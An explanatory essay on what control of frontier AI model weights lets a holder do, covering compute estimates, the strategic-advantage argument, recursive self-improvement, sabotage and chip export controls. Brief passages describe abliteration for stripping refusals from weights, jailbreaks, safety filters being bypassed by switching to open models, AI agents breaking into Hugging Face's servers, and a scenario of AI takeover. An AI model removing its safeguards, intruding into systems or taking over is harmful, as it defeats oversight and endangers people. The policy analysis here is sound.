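# How much power control of frontier AI model weights gives, and how governments could intervene

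## What model weights are and what their holder can do

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of these numbers. Differences in ability between models of the same design come mostly from their weights. The weights are stored as an ordinary computer file, and anyone who has that file, the program and enough suitable chips can run the model without the company that made it.

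Much of the argument about AI and power starts from that fact. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet. Others, including Moonshot AI in Beijing and Mistral in Paris, publish weights for anyone to download. Some people argue that whoever controls the most capable weights will control the future of AI and perhaps much else, so governments should guard these files, restrict their export or even take custody of them. Whether they are right depends first on what someone with the file can do, and "control of the weights" covers several abilities that often belong to different people.

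### How training produces the file

A neural network performs a long series of simple calculations. It turns a text into numbers, which the first layer multiplies by its weights. The layer adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. Each later layer does the same to the previous layer's results, using its own weights. The final result is a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Before training, the weights are random, so the predictions are useless.

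Training compares each prediction with the token that really does come next. The error, or loss, is L = −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right token: near zero if p is close to 1, large if p is tiny. Calculus then yields, for every single weight w, how much the loss would change if that weight went up slightly, and the training program nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss:

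w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. No engineer chooses the final values, and a person can learn almost nothing about what a value does by reading it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes the result as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge. In practice, "parameter" and "weight" mean nearly the same thing.

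Later stages of training use other signals. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and updates to the weights make the successful kind of attempt more likely. Mistral opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026, gave the model three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and then published the resulting weights. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work in a terminal, rose from 28% (Mistral's own figure for the preview) to 41%. Mistral describes both versions as having 1 trillion parameters, so the improvement came from better values for those parameters, and someone who had stolen the preview weights would have had a noticeably weaker model.

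Fine-tuning means continuing to train finished weights on a small set of new examples, for instance to teach the model a company's paperwork or to change how it behaves. It costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did because nearly everything the model can do is already in the weights.

The size of that file is the number of parameters times the bytes each one takes up. Mistral Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 1 terabyte at one byte per parameter and about 2 terabytes at two bytes, which keep each number more precise. Mistral also offers a compressed four-bit version, which takes up roughly half a terabyte plus some overhead. A portable drive can hold any of these versions, and a 10-gigabit connection moves one terabyte in about 13 minutes. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter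 and 1.4 terabytes at four bits, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

Mistral published the weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, on 29 October, two days after the planned date given in *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Mistral Large 4*, from the Austrian outlet news.at, reports the promise less precisely, as "by the end of the month", a deadline Mistral met.

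### Inference, and renting it

Running a trained model is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. The program feeds the user's text into the model, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Large 4 uses only some of its weights at each step. According to news.at, it contains 128 specialised sub-networks, or experts, of which only four, plus one that is always on, work on any given step. About 52 billion parameters, some 5% of the total, are therefore active at a time, which reduces the computation needed. But the next token may call for different experts, so in ordinary operation the whole file has to sit in the chips' memory. Few people own a machine that can do this, although a drive is enough to store the file. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, says the standard version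 needs eight Nvidia B300 processors and the compressed one needs four, and concludes that most teams would need a data centre or a hosting firm to run the model.

The software is less of an obstacle, at least for a published model. vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide*, written for the 675-billion-parameter predecessor, gives one short command that starts the model on a single eight-processor machine. A closed-weight model, whose weights stay with the developer and its chosen hosts, may have an unpublished design. In that case, an outsider with the weights file would also have to obtain or reconstruct the software that runs it.

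Most people never handle weights. They have hosted access, meaning that they send text to the provider's machines, which run inference and return only the output. The provider sets the terms and can change them. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) notes, for instance, that customers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cannot switch off the model's reasoning step, and that Anthropic's commitment to keep the model available runs only until 9 November 2027. Someone who downloaded Large 4 faces no retirement date but, as Cornelißen points out, gets Mistral's later safeguard improvements only by downloading the new version.

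### Five powers in one phrase

"Control of the weights" covers five different powers: running a model, modifying it, copying it, withholding it from others, and watching how people use it.

Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run the model, and no provider can suspend their account or refuse their requests. Hugging Face relied on this in 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. According to CBS News, the safety filters on advanced closed models misclassified Hugging Face's forensic work as an attack and blocked it, so its investigators used open-weight models instead.

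Possession and hosted access differ most in how far the user can modify the model. A hosted customer can sometimes get round the safeguards by phrasing requests cleverly (a "jailbreak"), but this does not change the weights, and the provider can notice and respond. Some providers also sell fine-tuning, on data that they can inspect. A holder of the file can change the weights directly. In one common edit, called abliteration, the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finds the direction in which the two differ, and alters the weights so that the model can no longer move in that direction. The refusals largely stop. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". A developer's safety figures for open weights, such as Mistral's report that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber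 requests on average, therefore describe the model before anyone has edited it.

Copying weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who receives a copy can run, modify and copy it in turn. No one can recall the copies afterwards, but a developer can attach a licence. Mistral's permits use, modification, further training and redistribution, but a company that sells hosted access to models needs a separate agreement for any commercial use. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that Moonshot asks for an agreement from firms that offer the model as a service and take in more than $20 million a year. Such terms constrain a cloud company with lawyers and a reputation to protect, but the weights work equally well for someone who ignores them.

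Withholding a model is a different sort of power, because it depends on who else has the weights. Moonshot sold hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro from 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. It could decide who used the model and on what terms for those twelve days, but it has had no way to shut anyone out since. A developer that publishes one version can still hold back another. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of K3.1 Pro, and Metro Libre reports that the published model solves 81% of the problems on an internal Moonshot test, while the unrestricted one solved 90.5%. If Moonshot kept the unrestricted weights, it has a model that is better at hacking than the one it published.

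Developers of closed models can give different customers different levels of access. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The companies can offer this access without giving anyone the weights, and they could not enforce these restrictions if the weights were public.

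Finally, whoever operates the servers can monitor how a model is used by logging its inputs and outputs. This let Anthropic find, ban and report accounts that had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development. CBS News contrasts this case with open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor use in this way. A person who runs a downloaded model on private hardware leaves no record with the developer.

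The table shows which of these powers each of six parties can physically or legally exercise. Contracts limit several of the entries.

| Party | Run | Modify | Copy | Withhold from others | Watch use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of a closed-weight model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, while no copy is loose | Yes on its own servers; elsewhere as the contract provides |
| Cloud host of that model | Yes, under contract | Only if encryption and access rules leave an opening | Same as for modifying | Only from its own customers | Often, depending on the set-up |
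| Customer with hosted access | On the provider's terms | Only through tuning that the provider sells | No | No | Own use only |
| Thief | Yes, with enough chips | Yes | Yes | Not from the developer | Own use only |
| Downloader of an open-weight model | Yes, with enough chips | Yes | Yes | No | Own use only |
| Government that can forbid distribution | No | No | No | Yes, before publication and within reach of its law | Only if it can demand records |

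The thief and the downloader have nearly identical rows. Stealing a closed model gives the thief the abilities that publication gives everybody, and it leaves the developer with a working model and all its customers. What the developer loses is exclusivity, and it may not know that it has lost it. (How such a theft could happen is a subject of its own.)

Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, so "closed" here means that the weights stay with the developer and a few large cloud companies. One of these, Google, sells a competing frontier model. How much a host could do with the weights in practice depends on encryption and internal access rules, but the law allows it to do very little. A government that wanted to get access to closed weights, or to cut off their use, could still go to the hosts as well as the developer.

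The government's row is almost the reverse of the thief's, because a ban on distribution lets a state keep a model from others but does not give it a copy. To run or modify the weights, the state would need the file and the chips, or authority over a company that has both. The ban also needs to come before the weights are published, because a later order would affect only the holders whom the state can identify and punish.

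### Who holds the leading weights in late 2026

The strongest weights are closed and mostly American. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models on knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, ranked Anthropic and OpenAI models in the top five places of its Intelligence Index on 27 October, led by Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 points and GPT-6 Astra at 57. PYMNTS reports that Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, then reached 65 and overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The best open weights are Chinese. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in the October ranking, shortly before TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed its publication. The Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 followed at 32, and Mistral Large 4 scored 26. But Alibaba, also Chinese, keeps the weights of its new Qwen4-Max closed. The best open model is 19 points behind Fable 5.2.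 EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still gave a gap of 11 to 12 points in December, which matches the distance to the October leaders. The size of the gap also depends on the work. In Arena's blind votes for the last full week of November, reproduced in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1483. By the usual Elo formula, users would prefer the Google model about 56% of the time. On the index's test of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra 63%.

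## The argument that the best weights decide who holds power

A 19-point lead on an index of test scores does not give Anthropic power over anyone. The argument that such a lead could come to decide who holds power, among companies or among states, has five premises:

1. The weights carry the capability, given the chips to run them.
2. Copies are nearly free, so one file becomes a large workforce. A company that has trained one good AI engineer has as many of them as its chips can run.
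3. That workforce gives its owner a military, cyber and economic advantage over everyone who lacks it.
4. AI speeds up AI research, so the leader pulls further ahead.
5. The leader can keep possession exclusive for long enough to use the advantage.

If all five are true, whoever controls the best weights gets a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to overcome all rivals. The conclusion is much weaker if any of them is false. If AI doesn't speed up AI research, exclusive control of the weights is still valuable, but perhaps only for the months until a rival trains an equally good model. If a rival can copy the weights, both sides have the AI workforce.

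This section covers the size of the advantage and the speed-up of research. The next covers chips, continued development and a model that obeys, which determine whether the weights alone are enough and whether their owner can run all those copies. The two sections after that deal with exclusive possession, first how rivals build an equivalent and then how thieves could take the original.

### Who makes the argument

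Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which discusses AI projects rather than model weights, asks whether a single project could get far enough ahead to shape the future alone. His answer depended on how fast AI improved. If AI went from roughly human ability to vastly more within days or weeks, the first project to get there would probably have no close competitor. If that took decades, several projects would probably be at a similar stage throughout. For speeds in between, he thought either outcome was possible.

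Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, tied the argument to weights in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that once AI could do AI research, companies would run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers and fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He argued that a lead of a year or two in the resulting systems could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991. His worst fear was that a rival would steal the weights of an automated researcher just before this rapid progress began and use them to make similar progress itself. Until that point, he considered research secrets a more valuable target than weights.

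In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, Chinese agents steal a copy of the weights of a fictional American company's best model. The theft speeds up Chinese research, but a shortage of chips keeps China behind. In one of the two endings, the AI systems themselves take over, so owning the best weights does not benefit the company.

The forum post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* makes the argument more bluntly. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. The post suggests that the first nation with an AGI that could rapidly improve itself might secure itself permanently and "dictate terms to all other nations as it wished". The author admits to having no expertise in government, and says little about how this would happen beyond faster invention of weapons and other technology.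 The post's historical comparisons are more useful. Governments slowed the spread of nuclear weapons a great deal and of missiles somewhat, but they tried to control cryptography and failed. A weights file is much more like cryptography software than like uranium, although AI chips are arguably more like uranium.

In Congress, the argument mostly appears as a concern about theft. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that Khanna asked about their defences and every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights. Khanna warned that China could wipe out the American lead with one click by stealing an advanced model, and that a theft by a hostile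 non-state group could endanger all of humanity.

These warnings need separate treatment. The warning about China assumes that the lead is worth a great deal and consists largely of weights. The warning about non-state groups doesn't depend on who is ahead, since a terrorist doesn't need the best model, only one that is dangerous enough.

Senators had asked nine companies similar questions in April. According to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026), they asked how many Chinese nationals each company employed and how many of those employees had privileged access to weights. According to Senator Banks's office (2026), they also asked whether the companies could stop Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for telling the government about threats. Like Khanna, the senators asked about security and assumed that the weights were worth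 this much protection.

### What the advantage would consist of

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes some of the most specific claims about the advantage. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. All three think no state should try to monopolise the advantage. They first argue that a collection of capable AI agents can rival a skilled workforce, so a country could turn capital directly into workers. Its economic strength would then depend on how good its models were and how many chips it had to run them on.

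They distinguish two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its opponents in most conflicts, for instance by using a cyberweapon to suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, but would still have to fear nuclear retaliation. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove the threat of retaliation. The state might achieve this by using AI to find every missile submarine and mobile launcher, or to build a working missile defence.

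Only the strategic monopoly fits Bostrom's term. A state with far better hackers has still not overcome a nuclear-armed rival that can retaliate. A strategic monopoly would require large numbers of sensors, interceptors or drones. An AI workforce might design them faster, but someone would still have to build, test and deploy them, probably in view of the rival's satellites. Hendrycks and colleagues say only that AI might make such weapons possible, and a stronger claim would be hard to support.

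Weights alone come much closer to giving power in cyber operations, because these run entirely on computers. The 81 serious Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found would have been as useful to an attacker as they were to the people fixing the browser. This advantage fades as defenders repair their software, but faster for some systems than others. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a browser gets frequent updates, while the software in power grids and water systems can go unrepaired for years or even decades.

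### What a lead in months is worth

One common way to measure a lead uses the time horizon, a metric from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose this length doubles every d months. If the leader starts at H₀, then after t months its model can manage tasks of length

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d)

A follower who trails by L months is where the leader was L months ago, at H₀ · 2^((t−L)/d). Dividing the leader's figure by the follower's gives the value of the lead:

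2^(L/d)

When d is 4, a four-month lead doubles the length of the tasks a model can manage. If the follower's model can manage tasks that take a person 8 hours, the leader's can manage tasks that take 16. When d is 1, the same lead multiplies the length by 16, so the leader's model can manage tasks that take 128 hours, or more than three working weeks.

So faster progress makes a lead more valuable even if the lead in months doesn't grow. It also means the leader loses more by pausing. A one-month pause, perhaps for a safety review, reduces the leader's factor by about 16% when d is 4 and by half when d is 1. The formula assumes that both sides double at the same rate. If the leader's AI speeds up only the leader's research, L grows too.

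However, a model that can do tasks 16 times as long does not necessarily give its owner 16 times as much power. The formula ignores how many copies each side can run, and a follower with far more chips could run many more copies of a slightly weaker model. The underlying measure also counts a 50% success rate as success, which may be fine for finding software flaws, where a failed attempt does little harm, but useless for running a power station. The value of a lead also depends on what it makes possible. If both sides' models can break into a certain network, the better one adds little there, but even a small lead could matter enormously if it allowed only the leader to design some weapon.

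The argument's biggest omission may be time. A follower four months behind will match the leader's current model in four months. An army that needs two years to build that model into its operations will not have finished by then, however large its initial advantage was. A short lead turns into lasting power only if its owner uses it very quickly or increases it.

### Does AI speed up AI research enough?

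Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate how a lead might grow by imagining 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed, which together would do the work of a million researchers. Yet the overall speed-up they discuss is only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. The dispute is over how much the extra research labour would speed up progress, since experiments also need chips and time, and ideas get harder to find. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself", because better AI can make AI research more productive without causing runaway progress.

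Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to put a number on the loop. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human staff and training chips. A better model adds to research effort. More research effort yields better algorithms, which reach a given result with less computation. Better algorithms then make the next model better. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage by which the output rises when the input rises by 1%, and progress accelerates by itself if

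(return to research) × (research effort's response to capability) × (capability's response to algorithms) > 1

Below 1, AI still speeds up research, but the acceleration dies away unless people and chips keep being added.

They set the return to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. To estimate how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Tripling training compute has been associated with a gain of about 7 points on that index, and they assume that tripling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. This gives an elasticity of 6.5 in their units. The missing factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means that each extra point on the index, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, must make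 research about 15% more productive.

The real figure looks lower, at about 9% per point. Claude gained 16 points between 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's engineers told the company that Claude made them about four times as productive. A gain of 9% per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points, while 15% per point would have compounded to about ninefold.

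Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high. Engineering is also only part of research, so the true gain per point is probably below 9%. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the latest models to add more per point than earlier ones did.

The threshold is just as uncertain. It is based on an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list Anson Ho's estimate of ten times, which covers the whole process of making a model. If Ho's figure is used in their formula and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. The evidence better supports "not yet", but that conclusion depends on which published estimate is used.

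The companies' own figures have been rising. According to Anthropic figures reported by Cunningham and colleagues, the code each engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. None of these figures measures how fast AI itself is improving. Engineers can merge more code without making more progress, and a share that has grown 100-fold may still be small if it started near zero.

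In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document released with the model, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up. This is compatible with engineers feeling four times as productive. Suppose two stages of training each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage needed no computation at all, overall efficiency would only double, and further gains would have to come from the other stage. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this sort, in which AI rapidly exhausts the improvements it is good at finding.

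Forecasters disagree about how likely AI progress is to accelerate. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, who are people with a strong record in forecasting contests, put the chance at 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Such a system might not make progress accelerate if each successor is harder to build than the last.

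Even a real acceleration might not bring much power. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely, at least in the near term, in work that a computer can check quickly, such as coding and mathematics, than in messier work, which makes up most of the economy. A company could make rapid progress on algorithms while its model became only slightly more useful to a factory or an army. Cyber operations are again the exception, because a computer can quickly check whether an attempt to find or exploit a software flaw has worked.

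An acceleration need not favour the leader either. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), when organisations share improvements, the whole field's progress can become self-amplifying even if no single organisation's progress is. Followers would then speed up along with the leader. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that even small gaps in technical skill between developers could grow into large gaps in capability and power. Whether the leader benefits therefore depends in large part on its ability to keep its improvements to itself, and secrecy about methods could matter as much as securing the weights.

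### A bid for monopoly invites sabotage

Even if a lead could grow into a strategic monopoly, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the other great powers would try to prevent it. A state whose rival is close to building superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) has reason to stop the project, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and they believe it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

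The means they list start with espionage and escalate to covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally to missile strikes and threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI. No one can currently protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, and an underground one would take three to five times as long to build, leaving more time for sabotage. For these reasons, they argue against a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a US congressional commission on China had proposed.

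They also don't expect exclusive possession to last. They argue that keeping the weights from the most capable states would take years of extreme effort and drive out foreign researchers (Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies). They would instead protect weights well enough to stop terrorists and ideological insiders, and let the superpowers compete over chips and drones.

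There are good replies to the claim about sabotage. A state has to know which project to attack, and training a dangerous model may look much like training the next chatbot. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this problem and propose inspections, but a leader confident of winning has little reason to let inspectors in. Sabotage also gets harder once training is over, because the developer can copy a few terabytes of weights to data centres around the world, as Anthropic in effect does by selling Fable 5.2 through three cloud companies. An attacker would then have to disable chips in many places, some of them in third countries.

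Most importantly, the nuclear comparison makes the threat to bomb a data centre look more credible than it is. Nuclear retaliation responds to an attack that has clearly happened, whereas a state that bombs a data centre strikes a nuclear power first, because of a forecast about software. Many governments would hesitate, and if AI progresses in small steps, waiting may never look like a bigger mistake than attacking.

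Quieter sabotage is more plausible, and it doesn't need to destroy anything. If the leader is four months ahead, spoiling four months of its training would erase the lead. The objection is therefore strong against a declared national project that aims at dominance and depends on one huge site, but weaker against the current situation, in which several companies release slightly better commercial models every few months. It also gives governments a reason to be careful about taking charge of those companies, since a rival could see that as the start of such a project.

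### Power through adoption

A different objection is that technology has mostly made countries powerful by spreading widely through their economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares the industrial revolutions and finds that the countries that gained most put general-purpose technologies to use across many industries. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States rose further by adopting machine-based manufacturing broadly, with the help of a large supply of ordinary engineers. On this view, a country that used the second-best model throughout its economy would become more powerful than one that had the best model but kept it locked away.

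Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a related argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and using those products, and argue that people and institutions limit how fast use can spread. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to reorganise their buildings and work around them. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (2024), Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues draw on the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg to make a similar point, that new technologies start out primitive and their eventual uses come from a long process of improvement.

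The economic evidence so far is consistent with this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Executives may be poor forecasters, and for much of the period they were judging models far weaker than today's. But anyone who claims that the best weights already bring economic dominance has to explain why so few firms report any effect.

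China may be seeking power by giving away the weights of its AI models so that other countries adopt them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are widely used across the American economy because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that their use is often hard to track. The committee describes their publication as a deliberate, state-backed effort to make other countries dependent on China. It compares this to the spread of Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers kept buying despite official warnings because it was affordable and worked.

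The comparison is limited because Beijing cannot recall a downloaded model. China's influence over users would have to come from later versions, paid services or flaws hidden in the models. Still, the best weights can matter little in ordinary business, as customers show when they choose a cheap model that is nearly as good.

Adoption matters much less for some of the uses that people fear most. A cyber command is a single organization and can start using a new model within days. AI research needs even less adoption, because the company that trains the model also employs the researchers who use it. Ding's cases are about economic growth over decades, and none involved a technology that might let one state disarm another. His objection is therefore strong against the claim that exclusive weights bring economic dominance, particularly when leads last only months, but weak against the claims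 about hacking and about AI that improves AI. Those uses depend more on how many copies the holder can run. Zelikow and colleagues suggested in December 2024 that competence in AI was already widespread and that computing power might be what mattered.

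## What the holder still needs: chips, continued development and a model that obeys

Two organisations that hold the same weights can do the same kinds of work, but the one with a thousand times as many chips can do far more of it. Estimating how many copies a holder can run requires only the size of the model, the speed of the chips and how fast each copy has to write.

### From chips to agents

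To produce one token, a chip performs about two operations for every active parameter. It multiplies the parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum. A model with 49 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than Mistral Large 4 uses, therefore needs

2 × 49 billion = 98 billion operations per token

Suppose a chip sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is about 30% of what Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do in theory at 16-bit precision. It would then produce

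(3 × 10¹⁴) / (9.8 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 3,000 tokens per second

An agent (one copy of the model working through a task) might write 50 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads. At that speed, one chip could run about 60 agents, and 10,000 chips could run about 600,000. Ten thousand chips is a small number for a leading company. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, puts Anthropic's computing power at roughly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025.

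These counts are upper bounds, mainly because of how fast chips can read memory. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before using it, and an H100 reads only about 3.35 terabytes a second. At one byte per parameter, the active weights take up 49 gigabytes, so a chip that read them again for every token would produce fewer than 70 tokens a second instead of 3,000. Operators reduce this problem by serving many agents together, so that the chip reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. This works less well for models built from experts, because different agents use different experts and the chips still have to read most of the weights.

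Each agent also needs its own memory, because the model stores intermediate results for everything the agent has read and written so far. A trillion-parameter model compressed to four bits per parameter fills about 500 of the 640 gigabytes of memory on a machine with eight H100s. By the calculation above, the eight chips could run 480 agents, but the remaining memory would give each agent only about 0.3 gigabytes. An agent halfway through a large programming job can need several gigabytes, so the machine might run only a few dozen. Newer chips have more memory and newer models use less per agent, which brings the real number closer to the upper bound, but reading long documents uses computation that the bound ignores.

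Even at a tenth of the bound, 10,000 chips would run 60,000 agents day and night, while a single machine would run a few dozen. Whether that difference matters depends on the job. A group that wants help with one weapon or breaking into one company may need only a handful of agents, but a state that wants to search every important program in a rival's economy for flaws, or replace much of its own office work, needs a huge number.

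More chips can also let a model do harder tasks, within limits. If a model finds a certain software flaw in 1% of its attempts, 100 independent attempts will find it at least once about 63% of the time. The real gain is smaller because copies of one model tend to get stuck in the same places, and there is no gain if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. For most work, though, the weights roughly determine which tasks the holder can do, and the number of chips determines how much of that work gets done.

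### How quickly a copied model falls behind

The short program that runs the weights only turns text into more text. An agent also needs software, usually called a harness, that connects the model to tools, selects the model's input at each step and condenses the record of its work when the record gets too long.

A good harness can greatly improve a model's performance. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to discover, and people can solve all of them. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026), which runs the test, reported on the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A thief who took only the weights would start closer to the lower figure. But a harness is ordinary code that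 competent engineers can write themselves, and a thief who can reach the weights can perhaps reach the harness too. The missing software would probably delay a capable organisation by weeks or months, and a small group might never catch up.

Meanwhile the developer keeps improving its models. According to Epoch AI, the research group behind the capabilities index in the previous section, the median model to top that index stays there for about seven weeks. The model that led Artificial Analysis's ranking on 27 October 2026 lost first place within two weeks. Someone who steals the best model halfway through its time at the top has the best model for perhaps a month, and spends part of that month getting it to run.

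Losing first place matters little by itself, since the new leader may be only slightly better. If the length of the tasks the best model can manage doubles every four months, it grows by about a third in seven weeks and eightfold in a year. At that rate, a stolen model stays close to the frontier for a few months but is far behind after a year, unless its new owner can improve it.

Improving it takes chips again, and also people and data. Mistral's three extra weeks of reinforcement learning on Large 4 show how much a short period of further training can add, but Mistral already had a supply of tasks and automatic graders, and staff who knew how the earlier stages had gone. None of that is in the weights file. Neither are the logs from which a company with many customers can learn where its model fails. A rival AI company would have most of these things already, which is why a theft by one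 would be worth much more than a theft by a criminal gang. (What it costs a follower to train its own model is a matter for the next section.)

The important exception is a stolen model that can do AI research, which Aschenbrenner fears, because it could do much of the work of a research staff. The thief's progress would then depend mostly on chips, both to run the model and to carry out its experiments. In *AI 2027*, China stays behind because it has fewer chips.

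Models keep their abilities as they age, so one that can help with a biological weapon today will still be able to in five years, even if better models have made it commercially worthless. Defences may improve in the meantime, but the age of the weights matters much less for this danger than for a race between states.

### Controlling chips instead of weights

A holder needs chips to run a model at scale and to improve it, so a government could control the chips and worry less about the weights.

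There is a strong practical case for this. A person can copy a weights file in minutes without anyone noticing, while chips come from a few factories, cost tens of thousands of dollars each and need buildings with a great deal of electricity. If one company is using a chip at full capacity, no one else can use it. And chip controls still work after the weights have leaked. No government can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, but a government can still affect who is able to run 600,000 copies of it. ChinaTalk makes this point about copied models too, noting that a company needs computing power to deploy even a stolen or distilled one at scale. (A distilled model is one trained on the outputs of another.)

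The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but for years Chinese companies could apparently rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as data centres there began selling computing power to customers in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because this is a service and the provider ships nothing to the user.

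On 16 November 2026 BIS filed a rule to stop China from using overseas AI chips remotely. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it. The rule took effect three days after filing, with public comments open until 19 January 2027.

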